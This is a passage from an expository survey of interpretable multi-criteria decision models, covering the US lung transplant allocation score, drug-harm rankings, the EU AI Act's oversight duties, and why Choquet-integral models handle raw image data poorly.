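Atienza and colleagues raise the need to check whether a case fits the model's premises. Suppose an analyst builds the tracking model for an airport with mostly commercial traffic, and the manager of a gliding airfield wants to reuse it. She can see that the model's completeness scale leaves out gliders and set its advice aside. A network trained on earlier purchases would give her a score without indicating that her airfield was unusual.

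An organisation can also examine the whole model before using it. Three curves and three weights determine the additive score of every possible tracking system. The buyer can check how the model scores extreme cases, such as a very precise system that misses nearly all traffic, and reject the model if she disagrees with the result. Testing a deep network on past cases shows much less about how it will treat cases unlike them.

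Monotonicity rules out some absurd results without any testing, but only if the analyst got the direction of each criterion right. If a longer credit history isn't always a good sign, a monotone model that treats it as one will apply that mistake to every applicant.

Finally, people who disagree with the advice can name the number they dispute. A supplier can argue that a weight of 0.4 on completeness is too high, and the buyer can change it and recalculate. *Review of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Finance Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Černevičienė and Kabašinskas, 2022) also counts transparency and the possibility of an audit among the attractions of multi-criteria methods. However, people may not use these opportunities to dispute or audit a model.

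### Rudin's case for readable models, and a reply

Besides objecting to the errors in post-hoc explanations, Rudin expects attempts to explain black boxes to perpetuate bad practice, because they distract people from building a readable model. She offers a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

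Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. A defendant could check the list against his own record and point out a wrong entry. Anyone can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women, and object. Rudin thinks such models are often available because many models usually fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

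*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) traces the neglect of readable models to machine learning's origins in low-stakes tasks, such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single error does little harm. It gives the example of the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. It questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and says most people never try to build an interpretable model.

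The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that reliable evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. If an opaque system saves more patients than a readable one, requiring the readable one could lead to avoidable deaths.

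The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies. Choquistic regression usually beat more flexible methods, but on the car evaluation data the best of those methods made a third as many errors as choquistic regression did. London's argument is strong where such a gap exists and errors have serious consequences.

It also needs an outcome against which to measure accuracy. A hospital can count the patients who survive a treatment, but it can't determine from such counts how much priority a child should have over an adult, so people have to examine those priorities directly.

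### A public score for donor lungs

The United States has used an additive model to rank candidates for lung transplants since March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's allocation rules, calls it the Composite Allocation Score. It replaced a system that classified candidates by hard boundaries, such as whether they were inside a circle around the donor's hospital. Each candidate now gets up to 100 points for each organ offer, and the offer goes first to the candidate with the most points.

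OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the criteria. Half the points depend on how long the candidate is predicted to survive over the next year without a transplant and over the five years after one. Other points go to candidates whose blood type, antibodies or height rule out many donors, to those under 18, and to people who have donated an organ. The rest are for placement efficiency, which favours candidates near the donor's hospital.

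*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) describes an AHP exercise that OPTN ran to inform the weights. Of the 196 participants, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients or recipients' family members. They took eight minutes on average to make 16 comparisons. Most groups gave children high priority and placement efficiency low priority. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and arrange their placement, ranked former living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

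The table compares these weights, with each group counting equally, with the final AHP weights of OPTN's lung committee (OPTN, 2021) and the two versions of the score. All figures are percentages.

| Criterion | Community AHP | Committee AHP | Score from 2023 | Score from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biological disadvantage | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
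| Under 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Former living donor | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The AHP exercise informed the 2023 weights but did not determine them, and they match neither AHP column. Survival after transplant has almost twice the weight the committee gave it in its own exercise. One reason may be that the community exercise asked about surviving at least one year, while the score uses five years. One participant had commented that the answer "would be different for longer-term outcomes". The committee also requested simulations of several sets of weights, with placement efficiency weighted from 6% to 40%.

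Alcorn also gives weights estimated from decisions under the old policy, in which distance had 81% of the weight. The drop from 81% to the new 10% exaggerates the change, because the 81% comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic ranges, distance still had the largest weight, but it was far below 81%.

### What happened after the change

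OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* compares the periods before and after the switch to continuous distribution. Per 100 patient-years, transplants rose from 281 to 327, and removals from the waiting list for death or being too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17. A patient-year is one patient waiting for one year. The median distance between the donor's and recipient's hospitals doubled from 192 to 385 nautical miles. According to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, six-month survival after a transplant stayed the same.

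This kind of comparison can't show how much of the change the score caused. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that the adult transplant rate was 351.7 in 2024, more than three times the 2013 rate, so it had been rising long before the new score. The supply of donors had also grown. In its one-year report, OPTN (2024) cautioned that the results were early and that changes in clinical practice could affect them.

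Deaths are even harder to interpret. The death rate among adults on the waiting list fell to 13.4 in 2023, then rose to 16.2 in 2024. Valapour and colleagues suggest that the rate fell at first because the sickest candidates got lungs quickly, leaving a healthier group on the list. If so, part of the first year's improvement was temporary. Among the sickest candidates, the rate fell from 214.3 in 2015 to 135.8 in 2024, but most of those years came before the new score.

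The first correction concerned blood type. UNOS, which ran the network, reported in its *Implementation notice* that three months of monitoring had shown an unexpected fall in the share of transplants going to people with type O, who can receive lungs only from type O donors. OPTN revised the points after a two-week public comment period (OPTN, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, 2023). From 27 September 2023, type O earned 5 points, type B 2.2382, type A 0.3032 and type AB none (UNOS, 2023). The transplant rate for type O rose from 218 to 263, close to its level before the new system.

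Because the model was readable, the committee was able to trace a bad result to one scale and change only that scale within seven months. However, the problem came to light only through monitoring of real transplants, even though the points had been public from the first day.

The curve for height may also still need work. Candidates between 150 and 160 cm have the highest death rate of any height group, at 19.1, yet they now get transplants at a lower rate than candidates shorter than 150 cm. Valapour and colleagues think the scale may give the 150 to 160 cm group too few points. That would be a fault in the marginal value function for height, so changing the overall weight on height wouldn't fix it.

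The inputs can also be inaccurate. The score gives up to 5 points for antibodies that make many donors incompatible. But Valapour and colleagues explain that hospitals report these antibodies mainly to keep as many donors as possible available to a patient, so the figures don't accurately show how sensitised the patient is. Anyone can check how the figures are converted into points, but this won't reveal that the figures themselves are wrong.

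### A dispute over five points

The latest change was more contentious. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the 2023 policy to a rise in the number of lungs offered or transplanted out of ranked order. OPTN's Board responded by raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and multiplying every other weight by 85/90. It also replaced the two distance scales with one.

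The five-point change greatly altered the trade-off between placement and urgency. Moving from the worst to the best placement rating used to compensate for 40% of the urgency scale (10/25), and it now compensates for about 64% (15/23.6).

The minutes of the Board's November meeting (OPTN, 2025) describe simulations in which waiting-list deaths rose when the weight exceeded 15%. At 15%, one of the proposed distance scales avoided most of the harm to children and people with blood type O, though short candidates remained sensitive to the change. The lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system, partly because out-of-order allocation was already falling. It voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that the 15% weight with this distance scale was the most responsible option if the Board insisted on acting. The Board approved an emergency change by 30 votes to 2.

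A month earlier, OPTN (2025) had recorded that the committee planned instead to adjust the priority for blood type to reduce disparities. In a letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient organisation, asked for the reasons behind the change and warned of more deaths among the hardest-to-match candidates. The foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* says the committee unanimously opposed the change, a stronger claim than the minutes support. The new weights took effect in May 2026 and will expire after 12 months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces them.

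Because the score is public, patients could see which points they had lost and what those points had been used for. But publishing the score gave them no vote on the decision, and the Board asked for public comment only after making it. Much of the dispute was also about evidence and procedure, which a list of weights can't settle.

The case complicates the idea that a human has the final say. Hospitals can decline an offer, and a review board can approve exceptions for patients whom the score describes badly. But the Board wanted staff to override the ranking on their own judgement less often. The decision maker here is the network that sets the policy, and it values consistent treatment of patients more than individual staff discretion.

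### Ranking drugs by harm

In *Drug harms in the UK* (2010), David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips used MCDA to rank 20 drugs by harm. At a one-day workshop, experts scored each drug from 0 to 100 on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime, injury and economic cost. The experts set the weights by swing weighting, and each drug's total was the weighted sum of its scores.

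| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol ranks first for overall harm because of its harm to others, although heroin and crack cocaine score higher for harm to users. Harm to users had 46% of the weight and harm to others had 54%. A reader who thinks harm to users should count for more can recalculate the ranking. If the weights within each group keep their proportions, crack cocaine passes alcohol only when the weight on users exceeds about 69%, so small changes to this weight don't alter which drug ranks first.

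Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson attacked the use of such rankings in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011), whose subtitle calls them a "false promise from false premises". There are good reasons to share their doubts, since a drug can do great harm because many people use it or because each user suffers badly, and the two cases call for different policies. Readers can't tell from alcohol's total score whether an evening's drinking is more dangerous than a dose of heroin.

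Legal status also affects how much harm a drug does. Some of heroin's harm comes from users not knowing the dose and from crimes committed to pay illegal prices, while alcohol's harm reflects how easily people can buy it. A government deciding whether to ban a drug needs to know how much harm the ban would prevent or cause. Ranking drugs under existing laws doesn't show that, even if experts score them carefully.

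Nutt replied that an imperfect ranking can still be worth using. Governments classify drugs anyway, and an explicit ranking with known faults may be better than a classification with little connection to harm. The original article had also acknowledged that it scored harms but not benefits, and that a drug's availability and legal status affect its harms. This is a fair defence of the ranking as a summary of expert opinion, but it leaves open whether that summary is enough for the decision a lawmaker has to make.

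Testing the weights can't settle that dispute, because people disagree about which options and criteria belong in the model. It may be better to compare laws than drugs. *DARE*, by Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, criticises MCDA tools more broadly for assuming that people can specify objectives, criteria and trade-offs in advance. Organisations often revise these while deciding, as when priorities or interpretations of the law change. *DARE* still considers the methods useful once the criteria have settled. Roy's school would probably answer that a good analyst expects such revisions, but a published ranking tends to outlast the discussion that produced it.

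### Emergencies leave no time for questions

A pilot with an engine fire has no time to compare criteria in pairs. *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications* (Djartov, 2025), a thesis connected with a cockpit advisory system at the German Aerospace Center, deals with choosing a new airport in flight. The crew has to consider weather, fuel, technical faults and the facilities at each airport while flying the aircraft. Only about 0.3% of flights in European airspace are diverted, but that is about 28,000 a year.

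Djartov's solution is to collect the experts' knowledge before any emergency occurs:

1. Experts' knowledge goes into a scoring function with hard and soft constraints. A hard constraint might exclude an airport whose runway is too short, while a soft one might lower the score of an airport far from a hospital.
2. A computer generates emergency scenarios in which factors such as wind, weather and fuel vary together realistically, because records of real emergencies are scarce.
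3. The scoring function labels the airports in each scenario.
4. A machine-learning model trains on these examples and then ranks the available airports in a new situation.

Djartov also tried training models to name only the best airport, but ranking suited the problem better. A ranking gives the crew an alternative if they know of a problem with the first choice, such as a runway that has just closed.

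The method saves time in the cockpit, but its judgements come from a function that other people wrote earlier, and the crew can't add a priority that the function leaves out. Success on synthetic scenarios mainly shows that the learning model reproduces the labels. Finding out whether pilots would agree with those labels requires a separate test.

One reason to use a learned model even though the scoring function already exists is that information in flight may be noisy or incomplete, and a learned model can be trained to cope with this. Djartov used some inherently interpretable models and explained others with SHAP. Rudin's objection applies again to recommendations that depend on SHAP, and the crew has little time to examine any explanation when they receive one.

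### Whether people spot a readable model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how a model's readability affects people's judgement. Across several experiments, about 3,800 participants in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and some participants could see how it turned them into a price, while others saw only its prediction.

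Participants who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice significantly more often when the advice was good. Worse, they were less able to notice and correct the model's large overestimates for unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, since people busy reading the coefficients may pay less attention to the apartment.

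This matters for MCDA because the model was a weighted sum, the most readable kind in the field. It also bears on the argument about premises, which depends on people recognising a case that a model doesn't fit when they can see how the model works. The participants often failed to recognise such cases, even though they could see everything they needed to.

The experiment doesn't show that readable models are worse in every setting, because its participants weren't property experts, had little at stake and hadn't helped to build the model. A transplant committee has months to study a score, and can run simulations and consult specialists. Even so, monitoring, rather than reading the points, revealed the blood type problem. An organisation would do well to have its software flag unusual cases, and to ask users for their own estimate before showing the model's.

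### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used to assess people's creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or prioritise emergency patients. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks.

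Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

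The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Some decision models may fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules people have written, so a weighted sum whose weights a committee chose would probably not count as an AI system. The same sum, even with identical weights, would be more likely to count if a bank had learned the weights from ten thousand loan files, although the boundary for simple statistical models isn't clear.

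If a model falls under the Act, readable parameters would help people interpret it and explain individual decisions. A loan officer could tell an applicant which criteria lowered her score and by how much. But the provider would still need to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and test accuracy. The apartment experiments also suggest that readability alone wouldn't protect the loan officer from automation bias.

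The Act also does not require the parameters to be readable. A bank could comply with an opaque model if its staff can interpret the output and it meets the other duties. Those duties include testing and documentation, so a bank that skipped them could fail to comply even with a perfectly readable formula.

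## Why these models handle raw, high-dimensional data poorly

The lung score uses a short list of measurements that doctors chose and named. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, none of which was selected with a decision in mind. Atienza and colleagues acknowledge that MCDA models handle such data poorly. There are five reasons, and some would apply even to a photograph with only four pixels.

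### Brightening a pixel can help or hurt

In a two-by-two image, 1 is a bright pixel and 0 a dark one. The model has to recognise a vertical bar, where one column is bright and the other dark. In each of the two images below, someone brightens the bottom-left pixel.

| | Before (top row / bottom row) | After (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 1 0 / 0 0, not a bar | 1 0 / 1 0, a bar |
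| Second image | 0 1 / 0 1, a bar | 0 1 / 1 1, not a bar |

The score for "vertical bar" should rise in the first image and fall in the second, but no monotone model can do both. The pixel goes from 0 to 1 in both images, so its marginal value changes by the same amount in each. Letting the marginal value function rise and then fall doesn't help, because only its values at 0 and 1 matter.

In *Learning monotone nonlinear models using the Choquet integral*, Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues (2012) defend monotonicity by arguing that no doctor would accept a model in which smoking more sometimes lowers the probability of cancer. They assume that the direction of each input's effect is known beforehand, and they mention a harder problem in which the learning algorithm has to discover it. Even the harder problem requires each input to have a fixed direction, which a pixel does not have.

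A model that multiplies inputs can recognise the bars. Let TL, TR, BL and BR be the top-left, top-right, bottom-left and bottom-right pixels:

score = TL × BL + TR × BR − TL × TR − BL × BR

The score is 1 for the two vertical bars and 0 or less for every other image. Brightening the bottom-left pixel changes the score by TL − BR, which is +1 in the first image and −1 in the second. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues discuss weighted sums that include such products, but prefer the Choquet integral because products allow the direction of an input's effect to change from case to case. Image classification requires such changes in direction, although they would be a fault in a model of cancer risk.

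There is a way around the problem, which is to enter every pixel twice, once as brightness and once as darkness (1 minus brightness). A 2-additive Choquet integral with six equal weights can then recognise the bars:

score = ⅙ × [min(TL, BL) + min(TR, BR) + min(TL, 1 − TR) + min(BL, 1 − BR) + (1 − TL) + (1 − BL)]

It gives ½ to the vertical bars and at most ⅓ to everything else. The model is monotone in its eight inputs, but brightening a pixel raises one input and lowers another, so monotonicity no longer guarantees anything about the image. That guarantee was the main reason for choosing the model.

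### Brightness is not satisfaction

A second obstacle is that the Choquet integral requires commensurate scales. Labreuche describes the scale from 0 to 1 as typically a degree of satisfaction. The buyer of a tracking system can say whether a score of 0.6 for position accuracy satisfies her as much as a score of 0.6 for completeness, but people have no degree of satisfaction with the redness of a pixel.

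Pixels share a physical scale, so comparing their brightness values and taking the minimum is meaningful. But brightness does not measure how well a criterion is satisfied. In a photograph of a black cat on snow, for example, the dark pixels show the cat. A Choquet integral would still treat those pixels as the less satisfied criteria, which limits what the brighter ones can contribute.

Rescaling the inputs doesn't solve this. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues describe two common methods. One subtracts the lowest value in the data and divides by the range. The other replaces each value with the share of training cases at or below it. They use the second because extreme values distort it less.

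Suppose one pixel ranges from 0.2 to 1 in the training images and another from 0 to 0.5. In a new image their values are 0.5 and 0.4, so a term that takes the minimum of the two uses the second pixel. Rescaling each pixel's training range to run from 0 to 1 changes the values to 0.375 and 0.8, so the term now uses the first pixel, although the image is the same. One scaling may predict better than the other, but neither measures satisfaction.

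This weakness also affects ordinary MCDA. Timonin (2016), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, writes that most work on learning Choquet integrals has fitted only the capacity and taken the value functions as given. That assumes a common scale for all criteria, which he considers "rarely justified in practice", even after a simple normalisation. Bresson and colleagues mention a 2014 method that learns the value functions and the capacity together, but this makes the fitting problem non-convex, so an algorithm may stop at a local optimum. For pixels, learning monotone value functions would still not solve the problem of direction.

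### Millions of weights

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs. This is the size of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows how the number of weights grows.

| Inputs | Weighted sum | Pairs of inputs | 2-additive, minimum and maximum form | General capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
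| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 100 | 1,022 |
| 3,072 | 3,072 | 4,717,056 | 9,437,184 | a number with 925 digits |

The minimum and maximum form has one weight for each input and two for each pair of inputs, or n² in total. About half of these are redundant. *RIGA* (2023), which presents an interactive search method, states that (n² + n)/2 values determine a 2-additive capacity. For the image, that is 4,720,128 values, one of which is set by the others because the total is fixed. A classifier with a separate integral for each of ten classes needs ten times as many.

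No one could supply these weights in an interview. An AHP analyst would need to ask 4,717,056 questions to compare every pair of inputs, which would take about nine years at one question a minute without breaks.

A computer can handle that number more easily. ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has about 11 million weights, and engineers train far larger ones. Even the general capacity is sometimes feasible. The Choquet kernel of Fallah Tehrani and colleagues accounts for every group of inputs, yet its computing time grows only with the square of the number of inputs.

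The shortcut relies on sorting. Among the groups that can be formed from the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, four have 0.2 as their minimum, two have 0.8 and one has 0.9. Without listing the groups, we can therefore calculate the sum of their seven minimums as 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 + 0.9 = 3.3. The kernel uses the same kind of counting to compare two options.

The paper tests the method on data with four and eight inputs, but it would probably work poorly on photographs. The lowest value is the minimum of about half of all groups of inputs, the next lowest of a quarter, and so on. With 3,072 inputs, the ten lowest values decide the minimum in 99.9% of groups, so a few dark spots would largely determine how similar two photographs appear.

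### Enough flexibility to fit accidents

A model that can reproduce almost any pattern of answers will also reproduce accidents in its training data and then predict new cases badly, which is called overfitting. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of models is. A family shatters a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, at least one model in the family gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter.

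For example, the family of all rules that accept a tracking system if its completeness exceeds some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can shatter one system but not two, because no threshold accepts the less complete system and rejects the other.

Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani, in *On the VC-Dimension of the Choquet Integral*, study the family that accepts an option when its Choquet integral exceeds a threshold. For an even number m of criteria, they prove that

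(m choose m/2) ≤ VC dimension ≤ 2ᵐ

where "m choose m/2" is the number of ways to pick half of the criteria. For an odd m, one rounds m/2 down.

To prove the lower bound, they take all the options that have value 1 on exactly half of the criteria and 0 on the rest. None of these dominates another, so monotonicity doesn't restrict how a model may label them. With the four criteria from the earlier voting example (position, heading, and completeness for commercial and for recreational aircraft), there are six such options. Suppose the buyer accepts only the one that is good on position and heading and the one that is good on both kinds of completeness. No weighted sum can reproduce this, but a Choquet integral can:

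½ min(position, heading) + ½ min(commercial, recreational)

The two accepted options score 0.5 and the other four score 0, so a threshold of 0.25 separates them. The same method works for any other selection from the six.

The upper bound follows from rewriting the Choquet integral as a weighted sum of minimums, one for each of the 2ᵐ − 1 groups of criteria. The VC dimension of a weighted sum with a threshold is at most the number of its inputs plus one.

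| Criteria | Weighted sum, at most | 2-additive Choquet integral, at least | General Choquet integral, at least | General Choquet integral, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 45 | 252 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 190 | 184,756 | 1,048,576 |

Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani also express the lower bound as a growth rate of at least 2ᵐ/√m. This expression omits a constant factor, so it shouldn't be used to calculate the bound for a particular number of criteria. For ten criteria it gives 324, while the bound they prove is 252.

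The figures for 2-additive models come from the result that a model limited to groups of k criteria has a VC dimension of at least "m choose k", where m is the number of criteria. For k = 2 and the 3,072 inputs of a small photograph, that is 4,717,056, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. *Machine Learning with the Sugeno Integral* (2020) finds the same exponential growth in a relative of the Choquet integral that combines weights and values using only minimums and maximums, so the concern applies to more than the Choquet integral.

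A high VC dimension is a warning rather than proof that a model will fail, because it describes the worst case. Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani point out that some methods with an infinite VC dimension predict well when something else constrains them. But choquistic regression overfit the Den Bosch housing data with only eight criteria.

### Weights nobody can read

Even if training produced a 2-additive model of photographs that predicted well, a person reading one of its 9,437,184 weights every second would need 109 days to read them all. Bresson and colleagues cite nine concepts as the limit of working memory, and the model has about a million times that many weights.

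A Choquet integral over raw pixels would be hard to interpret even with only three weights. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) describes the main difficulty of the Choquet integral as inferring its parameters and giving them an adequate meaning for the decision. A weight on the minimum of position accuracy and completeness has such a meaning, because the buyer can say whether she agrees that one is of little use without the other. A weight on the minimum of "red, row 17, column 9" and "blue, row 4, column 30" gives her nothing comparable to agree or disagree with.

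A weighted sum is somewhat easier to inspect. Its 3,072 weights have the same layout as the photograph, so a programmer can display them as a picture and see at a glance which regions count for or against a class. Weights on pairs of pixels have no such natural display.

### The grounding problem

Atienza and colleagues describe the main difficulty in explaining image classifiers as a grounding problem. People want explanations that use concepts such as "striped" or "blue background", but someone has to connect those words to the numbers inside the computer. Some researchers collect example images of each concept and train a small classifier to detect it. Others group similar image fragments and show the groups to the user without naming them.

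MCDA methods assume that this work is finished before learning starts, so their examples already consist of relevant concepts. In the air-traffic case, a tracking system's raw output is a stream of estimated positions. Before the buyer can use any decision model, engineers have to compare that stream with the aircraft's actual positions and count the aircraft it missed. This gives her a "completeness" score that she can understand, and she knows that higher is better.

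Grounding the model in concepts would therefore address several of these difficulties. Unlike any single pixel, "has wheels" counts in favour of "truck" in nearly every photograph. A model with a few dozen concepts also needs far fewer weights than one with 3,072 inputs, and each weight refers to something a person can name. Making the scores comparable is harder, because 0.6 for "wheels" need not mean the same as 0.6 for "trailer".

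A score can also fail to measure the concept it is named after. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) apply Choquet integrals to between 15 and 226 concept scores per image, taken from a network that matches pictures with text. They report that the score for a cat's tail rises even for photographs that show only the face. A readable formula that uses this score would then give a misleading explanation, because the score partly measures something other than the tail.

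### Many inputs are not many examples

"High-dimensional" data has many inputs for each case, which people easily confuse with having many cases. An additive model with three criteria has three weights and three curves, even if an analyst fits it to a million purchases. The extra purchases make its parameters more certain without making them harder to read.

In the choquistic regression examples, the house data had only about one case for every two free weights in a general capacity. The car evaluation data had about 28 cars per weight because it had two fewer criteria and many more cases.

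A 2-additive model of CIFAR-10 images would need about 130 million photographs to have 28 for each free weight. This is a rough comparison, not a statistical rule, but it shows that more data could in principle reduce the overfitting. More data would not give pixels a preference direction or make the weights readable.

Some MCDA methods, such as the exact ones for MR-Sort, do slow down as examples accumulate, but heuristics or gradient methods can avoid this.

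### What sparsity, selection and trees repair

One remedy is sparsity, which means setting most weights to zero. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights from the quantity their method maximises, so a weight stays nonzero only if it improves the fit enough. They note that the penalty simplifies the model but not the calculation that finds it, which still starts with a weight for every group. Another remedy is to forbid large groups in advance, as 2-additive models do. In *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023), Herin and colleagues learn sparse models from examples without first fixing the largest group size.

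Sparsity reduces overfitting and shortens the list of weights, but a sparse monotone model still can't recognise the bars, because no monotone model of the four pixels can.

Selecting criteria works well when most inputs are irrelevant. A bank with 500 columns of data on each applicant may find that ten are enough, and each of those ten has a name and often a preferred direction. But in the tiny image, every pixel matters. Without the bottom-right pixel, a bar in the left column looks the same as an L-shape. In real photographs, the useful pixels also change from one picture to the next, because an object such as a wheel can appear anywhere.

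Trees reduce the number of free weights the most. If each node can have at most nine inputs, a tree over 3,072 inputs needs 386 nodes in four levels. With 2-additive integrals at the nodes, it has about 17,000 free weights instead of 4.7 million, and a person can inspect one node at a time.

However, a tree of monotone nodes is itself monotone, so it can't recognise the bars either. Its nodes also lack names, because no word describes nine neighbouring brightness values the way "comfort" described something the car buyers in the earlier example understood before anyone built a model. MCDA analysts normally take the tree from an expert, but Atienza and colleagues used a random tree in their image experiments, even though their inputs were concepts.

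| Difficulty | Sparsity | Selecting criteria | Trees | More examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferred direction | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Values not comparable as satisfaction | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Number of weights | Smaller in the final model | Smaller if few inputs matter | Much smaller | Remains |
| Overfitting | Reduced | Reduced if few inputs matter | Reduced | Reduced |
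| Unreadable weights | Shorter list, same meaningless inputs | Shorter list, same meaningless inputs | Small nodes without names | Remains |

These remedies are therefore much more promising for a wide table of named measurements than for an image. The metro model, with 24 criteria in a tree, illustrates the first case because someone had already defined punctuality and regularity.

### Linear models have most of the same limits

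Linear and additive models outside MCDA also handle raw pixels poorly. Logistic regression can give a pixel a negative weight, so it doesn't have to treat brighter as better. But as Fallah Tehrani and colleagues point out, an input in a linear model has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The bottom-left pixel would need a positive weight for the first image and a negative one for the second. An additive model has the same problem, whatever curve it uses for each pixel.

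Linear models avoid some of these difficulties. They don't need a common scale of satisfaction, and with 3,072 inputs their VC dimension is at most 3,073, compared with millions for a 2-additive integral.

Other readable models also need someone to prepare the inputs. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests could not be applied to a scanned court file until someone had extracted the defendant's age, sex and prior offences. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, can recognise the bars in the tiny image because the effect of one pixel can depend on the answers about the others. On a real photograph, it would need many questions about individual pixels, and its reader would again face a long list of brightness values.

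## Training decision models as neural networks

When the inputs are named criteria, as in the bank's loan files, the difficulties with pixels mostly disappear, but the model is still hard to fit. An analyst fitting a tree of Choquet integrals, with a value curve for each criterion, has to find dozens of numbers at once. A linear programme can't do this, because the score multiplies unknown weights by unknown values.

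Engineers routinely solve such problems with neural networks, using backpropagation. The computer predicts an output, measures the error, and works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed. It then changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error. In 2020 Bresson and colleagues applied this procedure to a network design called NEUR-HCI. The trained network is a tree of 2-additive Choquet integrals, so an analyst can write it out as an ordinary decision model.

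### The parts of NEUR-HCI

Each criterion has its own small network for its marginal value function, which is a weighted sum of sigmoids:

u(x) = r₁s(η₁x − β₁) + … + rₚs(ηₚx − βₚ), with s(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function s is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. In each term, β/η sets the centre of the climb, η sets its steepness and r sets the term's weight. The r and η values must be positive, and the r values must add up to 1, so the sum always rises and stays between 0 and 1.

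For example, two steep sigmoids with r = 0.5 each, one centred at 0.2 and one at 0.8, add up to about 0.25 at 0.2, 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.75 at 0.8, with a nearly flat stretch in the middle. With enough sigmoids, the sum can come close to any continuous rising curve. For a criterion such as price, where less is better, the program first multiplies the measurement by −1.

A second kind of module computes the Choquet integral, with one hidden unit for each term of its minimum and maximum form. That makes n² units for n inputs, or nine for the three criteria of the tracking systems. To keep the weights on these units from becoming negative, the computer stores an unrestricted number z for each weight and uses

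w = ln(1 + eᶻ)

which is positive whatever z is. A z of −3 gives about 0.05, and a z of 0 gives about 0.69. Bresson and colleagues rejected the simpler method of resetting negative weights to zero because it made training unstable. A normalisation layer then makes the weights add up to 1.

This formula never gives exactly zero, so the minimum and maximum of every pair of criteria both get some weight. Those weights aren't unique, so Bresson and colleagues convert them to a unique form before reporting them.

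The network's modules follow the structure of the expert's tree. The car company's tree has six criteria and four nodes, so its network has six curve modules and four Choquet modules, with 21 hidden units in total, compared with 36 for a flat model. The expert has to supply the tree because, as Kazmierczak and colleagues note, the network's parameters match those of a hierarchical model only when the hierarchy is fixed beforehand.

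Suppose the tracking model with complementarity between position and completeness gives system A a score of 0.46, and the buyer says it deserves 0.50. Raising A's completeness value by 0.01 would add 0.006 to the score, because completeness counts both alone and in the minimum. The same increase in position or heading would add 0.002. Backpropagation therefore pushes up A's completeness value three times as strongly as each of the other two, and also adjusts the weights.

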